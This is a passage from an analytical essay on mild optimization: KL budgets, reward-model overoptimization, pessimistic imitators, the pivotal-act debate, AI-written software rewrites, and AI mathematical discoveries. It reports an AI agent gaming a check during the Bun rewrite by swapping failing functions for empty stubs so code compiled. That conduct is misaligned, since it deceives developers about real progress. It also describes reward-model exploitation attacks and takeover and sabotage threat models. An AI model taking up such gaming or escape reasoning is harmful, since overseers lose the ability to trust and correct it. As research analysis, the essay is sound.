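If the tails of true value are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the square-root ceiling still applies to it. At 0.0024 nats, true value can rise by at most 0.07 standard deviations, so almost all of the 15-point gain is error. The construction fails when rewards are normally distributed, because ln(1/p) then grows with the square of t and the divergence required rises with the threshold.

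"Catastrophic" here means that optimization brings no benefit. The true value stays about the same as under the base distribution, which may be harmless. A quantilizer can't inflate its score with so little divergence, because even the first row of the table requires multiplying a probability by ten million. But it can also lose its benefit. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the benefit of choosing only outputs above a threshold approaches zero as the threshold rises. If the independent error is light-tailed enough and true value has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps helping.

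These theorems prove that bad policies exist within the budget, but training might not find them, because an output with a base probability of one in a billion would rarely be sampled. Kwa and colleagues still expect trouble when a developer holds the divergence at a fixed target. More extreme errors then raise the score with little extra divergence, and the agent can free up divergence for them by giving up quality elsewhere.

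A bounded reward rules out unlimited gains, so a verifier that awards 0 or 1 avoids this problem. But bounding can also do harm. If a trading agent's profits and losses are clipped, every loss past the limit carries the same penalty, so the agent has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. On random tokens, Pythia's scores also looked roughly normal, but the result for Starling was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was very unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would have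 required a divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

So heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in the score depend on an answer's true value, so that whatever earns an undeservedly high score also makes the answer worse.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, a later paper, also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But in its attack experiment, a small language model learned to produce token sequences, often nonsense, that exploited a 2025 reward model from the Skywork series. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew heavier than a normal distribution's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Under a Rényi penalty,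 the tail was lighter and the separate score levelled off. The theorem concerns rewards under the base distribution, so a tail that appears during an attack doesn't strictly meet its condition. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can seem reliable until an optimizer finds its flaws.

Tail estimates are also fragile. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model to the tail nor checked that such a fit was stable. Zhou's own data, toxicity scores for text from four language models, first seemed to have very heavy tails. That was an artefact of a scale that stops at 1, and it disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and looked further into the tail. Because the study concerned a toxicity classifier, it is relevant here only for how tails should be estimated. Even with a better method,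 16,000 samples can't reveal much about outputs that occur once in a billion.

Light tails may not be enough for safety anyway. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems with six recent reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. With enough samples, the top score then tends to go to a wrong answer, even if both sets of scores are normal. They estimate that wrong answers catch up at around

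n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this puts the end of the useful range at about 260 samples. Best-of-260 sampling has a divergence of at most 4.6 nats, so even a modest budget could let a developer exceed that range.

### An imitator that asks for help

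Cohen and colleagues propose to repair the base distribution by making the imitator pessimistic, an idea from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person what to do.

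Suppose one plausible model gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and another gives them 50%, 50% and 0%. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, which gives 50%, 39% and 0%, and asks for help the remaining 11% of the time. An ordinary imitator that averaged the models would give the third action 0.5%, which an optimizer could amplify.

If the set contains the correct model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. An agent's divergence from the people then can't exceed its divergence from the imitator, so a budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured against the people. With any finite budget, the agent can't do anything the people would never do, because the imitator gives those actions zero probability. Requests for help also become rare, because the sum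 of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

However, the set has to be wide enough to include the correct model. To be 99% sure that it does, the designer must set the cutoff for plausible models below 1% of the correct model's starting weight. If describing the people took a 1,000-bit program, that starting weight would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the set could include a vast number of models with conflicting predictions. Until data narrowed the set, the agent might do little besides ask for help.

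Nobody knows how to compute this imitator or approximate it faithfully, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also acknowledge that keeping an agent from radically inhuman behaviour could limit what superhuman intelligence can do. Their paper offers "no roadmap to A+ performance", only one to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

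### The usefulness lost to a tighter limit

If a budget has to cover an agent's whole life, it leaves little for each task. Suppose the safe total is 100 nats and the agent divides it equally among separate tasks with normally distributed rewards. The square-root ceiling then gives the most it can gain on each:

| Tasks sharing 100 nats | Budget per task (nats) | Largest gain per task (standard deviations) |
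|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.045 |

If a single small budget had to cover 100,000 tasks, the agent would be almost indistinguishable from its base distribution. A developer can avoid this by giving each conversation a fresh budget, as is normal for chatbots, but the silent teacher needed only 10 to 20 nats to spoil a single conversation.

Experiments also show that too much caution can hurt performance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward model rather than the imitator, so that the reward model doesn't overrate unfamiliar answers. Policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than those trained without one when the reward model was ordinary, but worse when it was pessimistic. The paper's interpretation is that the penalty was excluding good policies.

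Hsu, Lei and Chen found a similar trade-off in *Best-of-Tails* (2026) when selecting from up to 1,024 answers. Best-of-n sampling typically ended in overoptimization. A more cautious rule, corresponding to a chi-squared penalty, avoided this but stopped improving early. They did better by adjusting the caution to each prompt, using a stricter rule when many answers scored close to the maximum. This recovers some of the lost usefulness but requires a reliable estimate of how the rewards are distributed near the top, and their estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

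## Whether transformative results need stronger optimization

A tight limit on optimization reduces an AI's usefulness most if the results people most want from advanced AI require exceeding it. Some researchers think they do, because in their view the most important job for an AI is to end the danger from other AI systems, which people have found no way to do themselves. Others expect the important results to come from a great deal of ordinary work done quickly, and large software projects from 2026 give this view some support. Whether a mild optimizer could do such work depends largely on whether its limit applies to each step or to the whole project.

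### The argument from a decisive act

In September 2021, the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed at length in writing what the first very powerful AI would have to do. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few actors would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) for three months to two years. After that, he thought, too many would have it, and one of them would destroy the world by making its AGI more intelligent. He concluded that somebody would have to use an early system for a "pivotal act" that prevents this.

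As an example of the power required, Yudkowsky described building self-replicating nanomachines and using them only to melt the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He was not proposing this and had a safer act in mind, which he did not name. He argued that any such act must require superintelligence, because otherwise people could do it now.

Applied to mild optimization, the argument has four premises:

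1. Preventing disaster takes a single act powerful enough to stop everyone else's dangerous AI.
2. People can't perform such an act, or they could already have done so.
3. A plan for it therefore has a negligible probability under any base distribution of human behaviour.
4. A mild optimizer can't make so improbable a plan likely without also being free to make catastrophes likely.

The first two premises are Yudkowsky's, and the other two extend the argument to mild optimizers. The fourth follows from the third, because any setting loose enough to allow the plan also allows every catastrophe more probable than the plan.

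Arbital's objection that a quantilizer will fail to reach improbable good futures is about a version that compares outcomes with what would happen if the agent did nothing. This version guards against an adversary who can make improbable outcomes disastrous, so the agent avoids steering toward a narrow range of futures, even where doing so would bring great value.

The objection has less force against a quantilizer whose base distribution covers actions, because an ordinary action can lead to an outcome that would otherwise be very unlikely. Suppose a cheap drug would cure a disease and nobody else will ever test it, but a competent researcher in the agent's position would test it one time in a hundred. Finding the cure is almost impossible if the agent does nothing, yet a 0.01-quantilizer over the researcher's actions could choose the test every time.

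### Many advances instead of one act

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) rejects the first premise but shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He agrees that powerful AI could permanently disempower humanity, and that there is probably no reward function that people would want an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. But he thinks that no particular act has to be pivotal, and that aligned AI could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth.

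Christiano also expects AI to become useful for research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Systems that suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes would help a little at first, well before any system could double the pace of AI research. The first transformative systems would probably learn skills on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, with many people involved at the start. Such work would suit a mild optimizer, because each contribution only has to be a good example of what a capable researcher might produce.

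Ngo had similarly suggested to Yudkowsky that the pivotal act might be faster progress on alignment itself. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kinds of work are safe.

Christiano also thinks that in almost every field of research, verifying a result is much easier than producing it, and he takes Yudkowsky to argue that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment. If people can't do this, a thousand small contributions are no safer than one large one, because nobody could tell which ones to build on.

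Neither position rests on much direct evidence. Christiano states most of these disagreements without argument, and grants that faster research doesn't remove the problem, since AI may fail at alignment where people have failed. Kosoy, in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, takes a middle position and prefers the term "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the protection takes. Such a system would still need aligned AI capable enough to run it. Giving up the single act therefore lowers the capability required by an unknown amount but doesn't eliminate the requirement.

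### Why people leave possible things undone

The second premise assumes that if people haven't done something, they can't. But people also leave things undone because they lack labour, time or agreement. If a research programme takes people 20 years, they can't finish it in a window of three months to two years, even if every step is ordinary. To finish in time, an AI would have to work 10 to 80 times faster than people, but it wouldn't need better ideas than theirs.

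Carey's point that imitation makes work faster but not better relies on distinguishing "speed superintelligence" from "quality superintelligence". Speed alone would be enough for the 20-year programme. Christiano puts roughly even odds on imitation of human thought being economically competitive when transformative AI arrives. He reports that Yudkowsky is fairly confident this imitation can't produce powerful systems, because too much human thinking is hidden.

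Pointing to a shortage of labour doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, though. Governments could pay for thousands of researchers if they knew what to ask them for. Extra labour also can't make rival countries reach an agreement, although it might produce the evidence that persuades them.

### Three large software projects

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

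Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 1,448 files, or 535,496 lines. For each change, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning. Fixing the links between the new program's parts then revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Finally, they fixed failures in Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in.

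After 11 days and 6,502 commits (saved changes), every test passed on all six platforms. The computation cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, with no time for other improvements, and writes "We never would've done that." Yet the work consisted of translating files, fixing compiler errors and repairing tests, all tasks that competent engineers do every day.

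Proxy gaming was still possible even though the steps were ordinary. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that failed to compile with empty stand-ins. He gave the reviewing agents a stricter rule, and the problem stopped within hours. The translation also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed.

A lot of work also remained after the 11 days. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, pointed out on 27 July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release, and that the number of open changes proposed by its bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The new version came out by early September, after months of further fixes, according to *AI烧光16.5万美金* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the human team's year would have ended in a release, the agents were about 33 times as fast at getting the tests to pass,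 but only about three times as fast at reaching a release.

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent took longer but followed a similar pattern. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite produced over 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, cost around $120,000, and took three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimated that a whole team without agents would have needed a year or two.

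GitHub's agents replaced one component at a time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, proposed changes that others can review before they enter the program. Toub also had more help than the headlines suggested. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) reports that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software, although no human read all 800,000 lines.

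Rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as a specification, as Engineer's Codex explains, though agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. New software is harder because the right result is often unclear in advance. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project that started with no human-written code. Three engineers directed Codex agents, which produced about a million lines in five months through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, but the project shows that agents can work on this scale without an old program to copy.

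These projects show that the fact that nobody has done something is weaker grounds for concluding that nobody could. They are weaker evidence about mild optimization, because none of the agents was a quantilizer and none of these accounts includes a measurement of how far the agents departed from a base distribution. A step that looks ordinary to an engineer may still be improbable under a particular reference model.

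### Plausible steps and improbable projects

Suppose a project needs N steps and the base distribution gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole project then succeeds with probability pᴺ. The table uses the real step counts of the three projects with made-up values of p:

| Project | Steps | p = 90% | p = 99% | p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's rewrite | 128 pull requests | 1 in 720,000 | 28% | 88% |
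| OpenAI's new software | 1,500 pull requests | 1 in 4 × 10⁶⁸ | 1 in 3.5 million | 22% |
| Bun's rewrite | 6,502 commits | 1 in 3 × 10²⁹⁷ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁸ | 1 in 670 |

The rows show how quickly small chances of failure add up, but not which project was hardest, because commits are usually smaller than pull requests.

At p = 90%, an agent could complete Bun's rewrite with very mild selection at each step. If the proxy reward ranks right steps above wrong ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.9 discards the worst tenth of its options each time and never makes a mistake. Its KL divergence is only 0.105 nats per step, but 685 nats over the whole project. Limiting the project's total divergence to 10 nats would allow a success rate of at most about 1.5%. A single quantilizer choosing among whole projects with a divergence of 10 nats would have practically no chance of success.

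A project that depends on one brilliant idea behaves differently. Compare GitHub's 128 steps at 90% each with a project of the same length in which 127 steps are certain and the remaining one would occur to people once in a million attempts:

| Limit | 128 steps at 90% each | 127 certain steps and one brilliant idea |
|---|---|---|
| None (base distribution) | 1 in 720,000 | 1 in a million |
| q = 0.9 at each step | 100% | 1 in 900,000 |
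| q = one in a million for the project | 100% | 100% |

The two projects are about equally improbable as a whole, so a limit on the whole project restricts both about equally. With a mild limit on each step instead, the laborious project can succeed, but the inspired one remains almost as improbable as before. An agent with a mild per-step limit could therefore do transformative work if that work is mostly labour, but if it depends on ideas that people almost never have, the agent needs a much looser limit, at least on the steps where those ideas occur.

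A per-step limit allows harmful results that take many steps as easily as beneficial ones. Suppose a disaster takes 200 steps, such as small reductions in the safety margins of an electricity grid, and engineers would take each one 90% of the time. The base probability of the full sequence is about one in 1.4 billion. With q = 0.9 at each step and a proxy reward that favours these steps, the full sequence could become certain. The limit works much better against a disaster that takes only one action. If that action has a base probability of one in a billion at every step, its total probability over 6,502 steps with the same q is at most about 1 in 138,000.

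The developer also has to decide what counts as a step. With q = 0.9 for each of 128 pull requests, an agent can multiply a sequence's probability by up to 720,000. If each pull request becomes ten commits with the same q, the factor grows to about 4 × 10⁵⁸. A budget for the whole project avoids this problem, because the total divergence doesn't depend on how the developer divides the work.

The table also assumes that the base distribution never corrects a mistake, whereas real engineers test their work and try again. If each attempt at a step succeeds half the time, the tests catch every failure, and each step allows up to 20 attempts, the chance that all 6,502 steps succeed is 99.4%. An agent that works this way hardly departs from a base distribution of engineers who test and repair their code. Reaching the same success rate from a base distribution of single, unchecked attempts requires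 a divergence of about 4,500 nats.

What people ask for matters in the same way. Left to themselves, the Bun team would almost certainly never have started a year-long port, so a base distribution over the team's own plans would give it very little probability. Once Sumner had made the improbable decision to ask for a port, translating the next file was the obvious thing for the agents to do. For a pivotal act, somebody would have to know what to ask for, and Yudkowsky's second premise amounts to saying that nobody does.

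### What would count as transformative

By Yudkowsky's standard, a result is transformative only if it protects the world from everyone else's AI, so a software rewrite or even a great theorem would not count. When Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly shallow system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, by memorizing many patterns of proof and searching widely. But this would save the world only if a proof were all that was needed, as in his example of aliens who trade an aligned superintelligence for one.

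Christiano's standard is lower, and AI can meet it gradually. AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, or that convinces governments of the danger, would count even if no single result were decisive. A mild agent that doubled the output of alignment researchers would be a transformative success by this standard, but by Yudkowsky's it would matter only if the research made the world safe before dangerous AI spread.

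Software projects could provide better evidence about the kind of optimization required. They record every change, so a developer with access to the reference model could estimate how probable each accepted change was before any selection. If the divergence from the reference model is spread thinly over thousands of changes, the project was mostly labour, and a mild limit on each step might have been enough. If a handful of changes account for most of the divergence, the project needed stronger selection at those points. The same analysis of a research project would be even more informative, because research has no old program to serve as a specification.

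The dispute over a decisive act is harder to settle by experiment. The case for a single act would weaken if mild agents produced alignment research that experts could check and that still worked on more capable systems, but their failure wouldn't show that a stronger optimizer could succeed safely. The second premise is easier to test and requires no AI. A credible written plan for ending the danger would refute it if every step were something people know how to do but can't afford or can't finish in time.

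## Discoveries that people would almost never have made

Whether a mild optimizer can reach superhuman results depends partly on how unlikely those results are under a model of human behaviour. The best-known estimate is for one move in the board game Go, and it is less extreme than the move's fame suggests. Nobody has measured this probability for the mathematical discoveries that AI systems made in 2026.

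### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. It turned out to be a strong move, and AlphaGo won the game.

DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's neural networks to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from online games between strong amateurs. After the game, David Silver, who led the project, looked up the probability this network had assigned to move 37, which was about 1 in 10,000.

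Making a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 certain takes a divergence of ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats, which a budget of 10 nats for the whole game would cover. A quantilizer applied to each move would need q = 0.0001 to make that move certain. With q = 0.1, the move's probability could rise to at most 1 in 1,000.

The figure is only a rough guide to what people would do. It describes amateurs' play, and a champion with two hours to think might see moves that they would miss. DeepMind also judged the network mainly by how often its first choice matched the human's, which is weak evidence of how accurate its very small probabilities are.

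It is also not rare for someone to play a move with an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000. More than 300 moves were legal at move 37. If 200 of them each had that probability, people would play one of them 2% of the time, though it would usually be a bad one. Lee's celebrated move in the fourth game, which he won, had about the same estimated probability as move 37.

AlphaGo found the move by searching ahead. It first examined the moves that its model of human play rated most probable. The more often it examined a move, the less that probability counted and the more its estimate of the chance of winning did. The model of human play therefore guided the search without limiting how far AlphaGo could depart from human play.

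A whole game can require much more divergence than a single move. AlphaGo played 106 moves in the second game. If each had been as improbable as move 37, making them all certain would have taken 976 nats. If the other 105 moves had each had a probability of 50%, making them certain would have taken 73 nats, eight times as much as move 37, because always choosing a likely move also departs from people's varied play.

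But an agent doesn't have to fix every move to win. Suppose an imitator of strong amateurs would beat Lee once in 100,000 games. A policy that always beat him would then need at least 11.5 nats per game, by the earlier result on raising the probability of an event, and at least 1,150 nats over a hundred games. The nats also add up in a research programme that depends on many rare ideas, since ten ideas as improbable as move 37 would take 92 nats.

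### Superhuman play without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), learned only from games against itself, starting from random moves. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which was stronger than the version Lee played and had first learned from human games.

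DeepMind also trained a network of the same design only on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, getting about 54% right compared with about half. But AlphaGo Zero was already the stronger player after a day of training.

People and machines play many of the same good moves. The networks differed greatly in strength but only slightly in how often their first choice matched a professional's. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard sequences that people play in the corners, although it later came to prefer some of its own variations.

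These percentages can't be converted into a divergence. They come from positions in professionals' games, which may differ from the positions AlphaGo Zero would reach, and a near miss affects them as much as an astonishing move does. Measuring the divergence would require averaging the log-ratio of the two networks' probabilities over AlphaGo Zero's own games.

AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can become superhuman without a human base distribution. It could optimize without restraint because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Its success is poor evidence for mild optimization, since nothing kept it near human play.

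### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An improbable research idea is much longer than a single move. The problem 3-SAT is to decide whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies every rule in a list. Each rule names three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", and at least one of them must hold. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ settings to try.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time. If ETH is true, better algorithms could lower the exponent per variable, but never below c.

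In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic proved the hypothesis false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent still grows with n, but the exponent per variable shrinks towards zero, so no constant c can hold.

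Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard. For example, it implied that no method for finding k mutually connected points in a network could do much better than trying every group of k points. Such results have lost their support, although Fortnow notes that they may still be true. The new algorithm yields no new results for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities.

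Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of results relied on the hypothesis. They propose falling back on a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which they prove is equivalent to saying that no algorithm runs in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε above zero. The new algorithms are far slower than that, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n.

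### How the systems found it

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model found its disproof on the same day and had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, one day later.

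Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains the idea. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables, in which every two tables share a string of bits. The number of settings that satisfy the formula is then a sum over all possible strings, and the expensive part is making sure that each pair of tables agrees on its string. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

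1. Replace a set of these agreement tests with an exact sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted.
2. Calculate each term in whatever order is cheapest for it.
3. Merge groups of tables and repeat the process on the smaller network.

Each extra level of this process squares the number of tables it can handle, which doubles the logarithm of that number. In the version Majdoddin analyses, each level also divides the exponent per bit by √2. The exponent per bit therefore falls as one over the square root of the logarithm, which produces the √log n in the running time.

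The gain grows far too slowly to be useful. Even after improving the analysis, Majdoddin estimates that the algorithm's proved bound beats the best known methods for general 3-SAT only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting of the variables on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

An agent rewarded for measured speed would therefore have had no reason to choose either algorithm. Only a proof could show their advantage, so the systems needed a proxy reward that gave credit for proofs.

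People quickly found shorter proofs of the same result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof by 28 October, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary one of 18 pages. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalize them.

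### Producing an idea and recognizing it

Calling a discovery "improbable" can refer to any of these:

- **Production probability:** the chance that a person in a given position comes up with the idea.
- **Acceptance probability:** the chance that a person accepts the idea after seeing it and having time to examine it.
- **Text probability:** the probability that a language model assigns to a particular text expressing the idea.

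People can be extremely unlikely to come up with an answer that they would readily accept. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Someone guessing nine-digit numbers at random would hit on the smaller factor about once in 900 million tries. But anyone who can multiply will accept the answer once they see it, because checking it takes a single multiplication, however many wrong numbers there are.

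A short idea can still be hard to accept. AlphaGo's move 37 can be described by naming one point on the board, but nobody could verify it by looking, and its quality became clear only as the game went on. If AlphaGo had needed a commentator's approval for each move, it might never have played move 37.

A proof is longer, but every step can be checked, although checking can take a lot of work. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, so a team prepared a clearer one before the release. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as a form of raw research data.

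Experts also accept results they don't yet understand. Fortnow hadn't verified the proof but called it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes relying on authors and other readers for several famous human proofs too. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumed that an AI proof of a problem left open since 2016 was correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly existed. Yuen still expected to need time to digest the proof. A proof checker can thus raise the probability that experts accept a result long before anyone could explain the idea to a colleague.

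The probability of the text is a poor guide to either of the others. Suppose an 18-page proof has 12,000 tokens, and a language model assigns it an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token. The exact text then has a probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10²⁶⁰⁶. An 18-page paper with nothing new in it would have a similar probability, because there are so many ways to word anything.

The production probability is the sum of the probabilities of every wording that would convey the idea. If there were e⁵⁹⁹⁰ such wordings, each as improbable as this one, a model would express the idea about once in 22,000 attempts. Making the idea certain would then take 10 nats, compared with 6,000 for one exact wording. For move 37, the probability of the idea and the probability of the exact wording are nearly the same, because the move can be written in only one way.

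### What a long human failure shows

| Discovery | Production by a person | Acceptance by a person | Language model's probability for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | About 1 in 10,000, by a network's estimate | Not measured; commentators doubted it at first | Not measured |
| Refutation of ETH | Not measured; nobody published one in 27 years | Not measured; experts treated it as true within days | Not measured |

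The 27 years without a refutation are only weak evidence that the production probability was tiny. If 1,000 independent attempts had all failed, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 0.3%. Raising a 0.3% chance to certainty takes only 5.8 nats. But the same failures would also be consistent with a success rate of one in a billion or less.

People may also have made few serious attempts. OpenAI's announcement described the hypothesis as widely believed, so a researcher had little reason to spend years trying to refute it. If one researcher in 1,000 tries and one in 1,000 of those succeeds, the production probability is one in a million, or 13.8 nats. Asking an agent for a refutation removes the first factor of 1,000, which is half of the nats, before any optimization.

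Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects AI to find easy solutions to more problems that are thought to be hard.

That can't be the whole explanation. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Noga Alon, whom OpenAI quotes, thought it fair to say that every mathematician in the field had considered the problem, yet he found the answer surprising.

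That solution used existing tools in what appeared to be a new way. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Jacob Tsimerman suggested that AI systems can keep going for longer, and in more treacherous territory, without being overwhelmed. People may therefore be unlikely to make some discoveries because the search is long and discouraging, even if no single step requires extraordinary insight.

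AI success rates can't fill the gaps in the table. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received before an earlier release that October. That rate is for a highly optimized system on a selected set of problems. Two companies' systems refuted the hypothesis on the same day, which suggests that the strongest models had become able to find the idea, but doesn't show how much their training added to their base models.

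### What this means for a mild optimizer

A limit on how far an agent can diverge from human behavior restricts each output according to how likely people are to produce it. If a researcher would produce a certain proof once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer could produce it at most once in ten million, even if every expert would accept it on sight.

Stronger selection is safer when correct answers can be recognized reliably. If a test accepts only correct proofs, an agent can keep drawing attempts from the base distribution until one passes, which takes a billion attempts on average if the success rate is one in a billion. This selection is extreme, but it can't let a false proof through. The test protects only against the errors it checks for, so this method suits mathematics better than, say, plans for running a country.

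Whether people accept an idea is a weaker test, because they also accept persuasive mistakes. An agent that searches through a billion arguments for one that experts will accept may find a sound argument that nobody had thought of, or one with a flaw that nobody notices. A high probability of acceptance helps only if people rarely accept bad ideas that an optimizer has selected for their appeal.

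A discovery also changes what people are likely to do next. Before October 2026, people were very unlikely to find an elementary refutation of the hypothesis, but a month later Mazor and Pass had written one. An agent that imitates researchers who know the new result could build on it with far less divergence than the original discovery required.

A production probability of one in ten billion is too small to measure by direct sampling, but it might be possible to estimate it by breaking the idea into steps. Suppose a discovery takes five steps, and people or a model without knowledge of the result find each step once in 100 attempts after seeing the previous ones. A few thousand attempts at each step would give a usable estimate of its rate, and multiplying the five rates gives one in ten billion, or 23 nats. The true probability could be higher, because this counts only one route to the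 idea. Nobody has published such a measurement for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

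## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their base

Researchers can measure how likely a base model is to solve an ordinary mathematics or programming problem by sampling many answers and checking them automatically. The results show how far reinforcement learning has to move the model from its base before it solves the problem reliably. On standard benchmarks, training has mostly made models more likely to produce solutions the base model already finds sometimes, which in principle requires moving them only a few nats from the base per problem. In a few experiments, training has also led to solutions that the base model never produced in testing.

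### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For s = 1/64, this is 1.6% with one attempt, 63.5% with 64 and 98% with 256.

If training only makes existing successes more frequent, the trained model solves more problems than the base model when each gets one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base model catches up as the number of attempts, k, grows. The trained model should stay ahead even at large k if training adds abilities.

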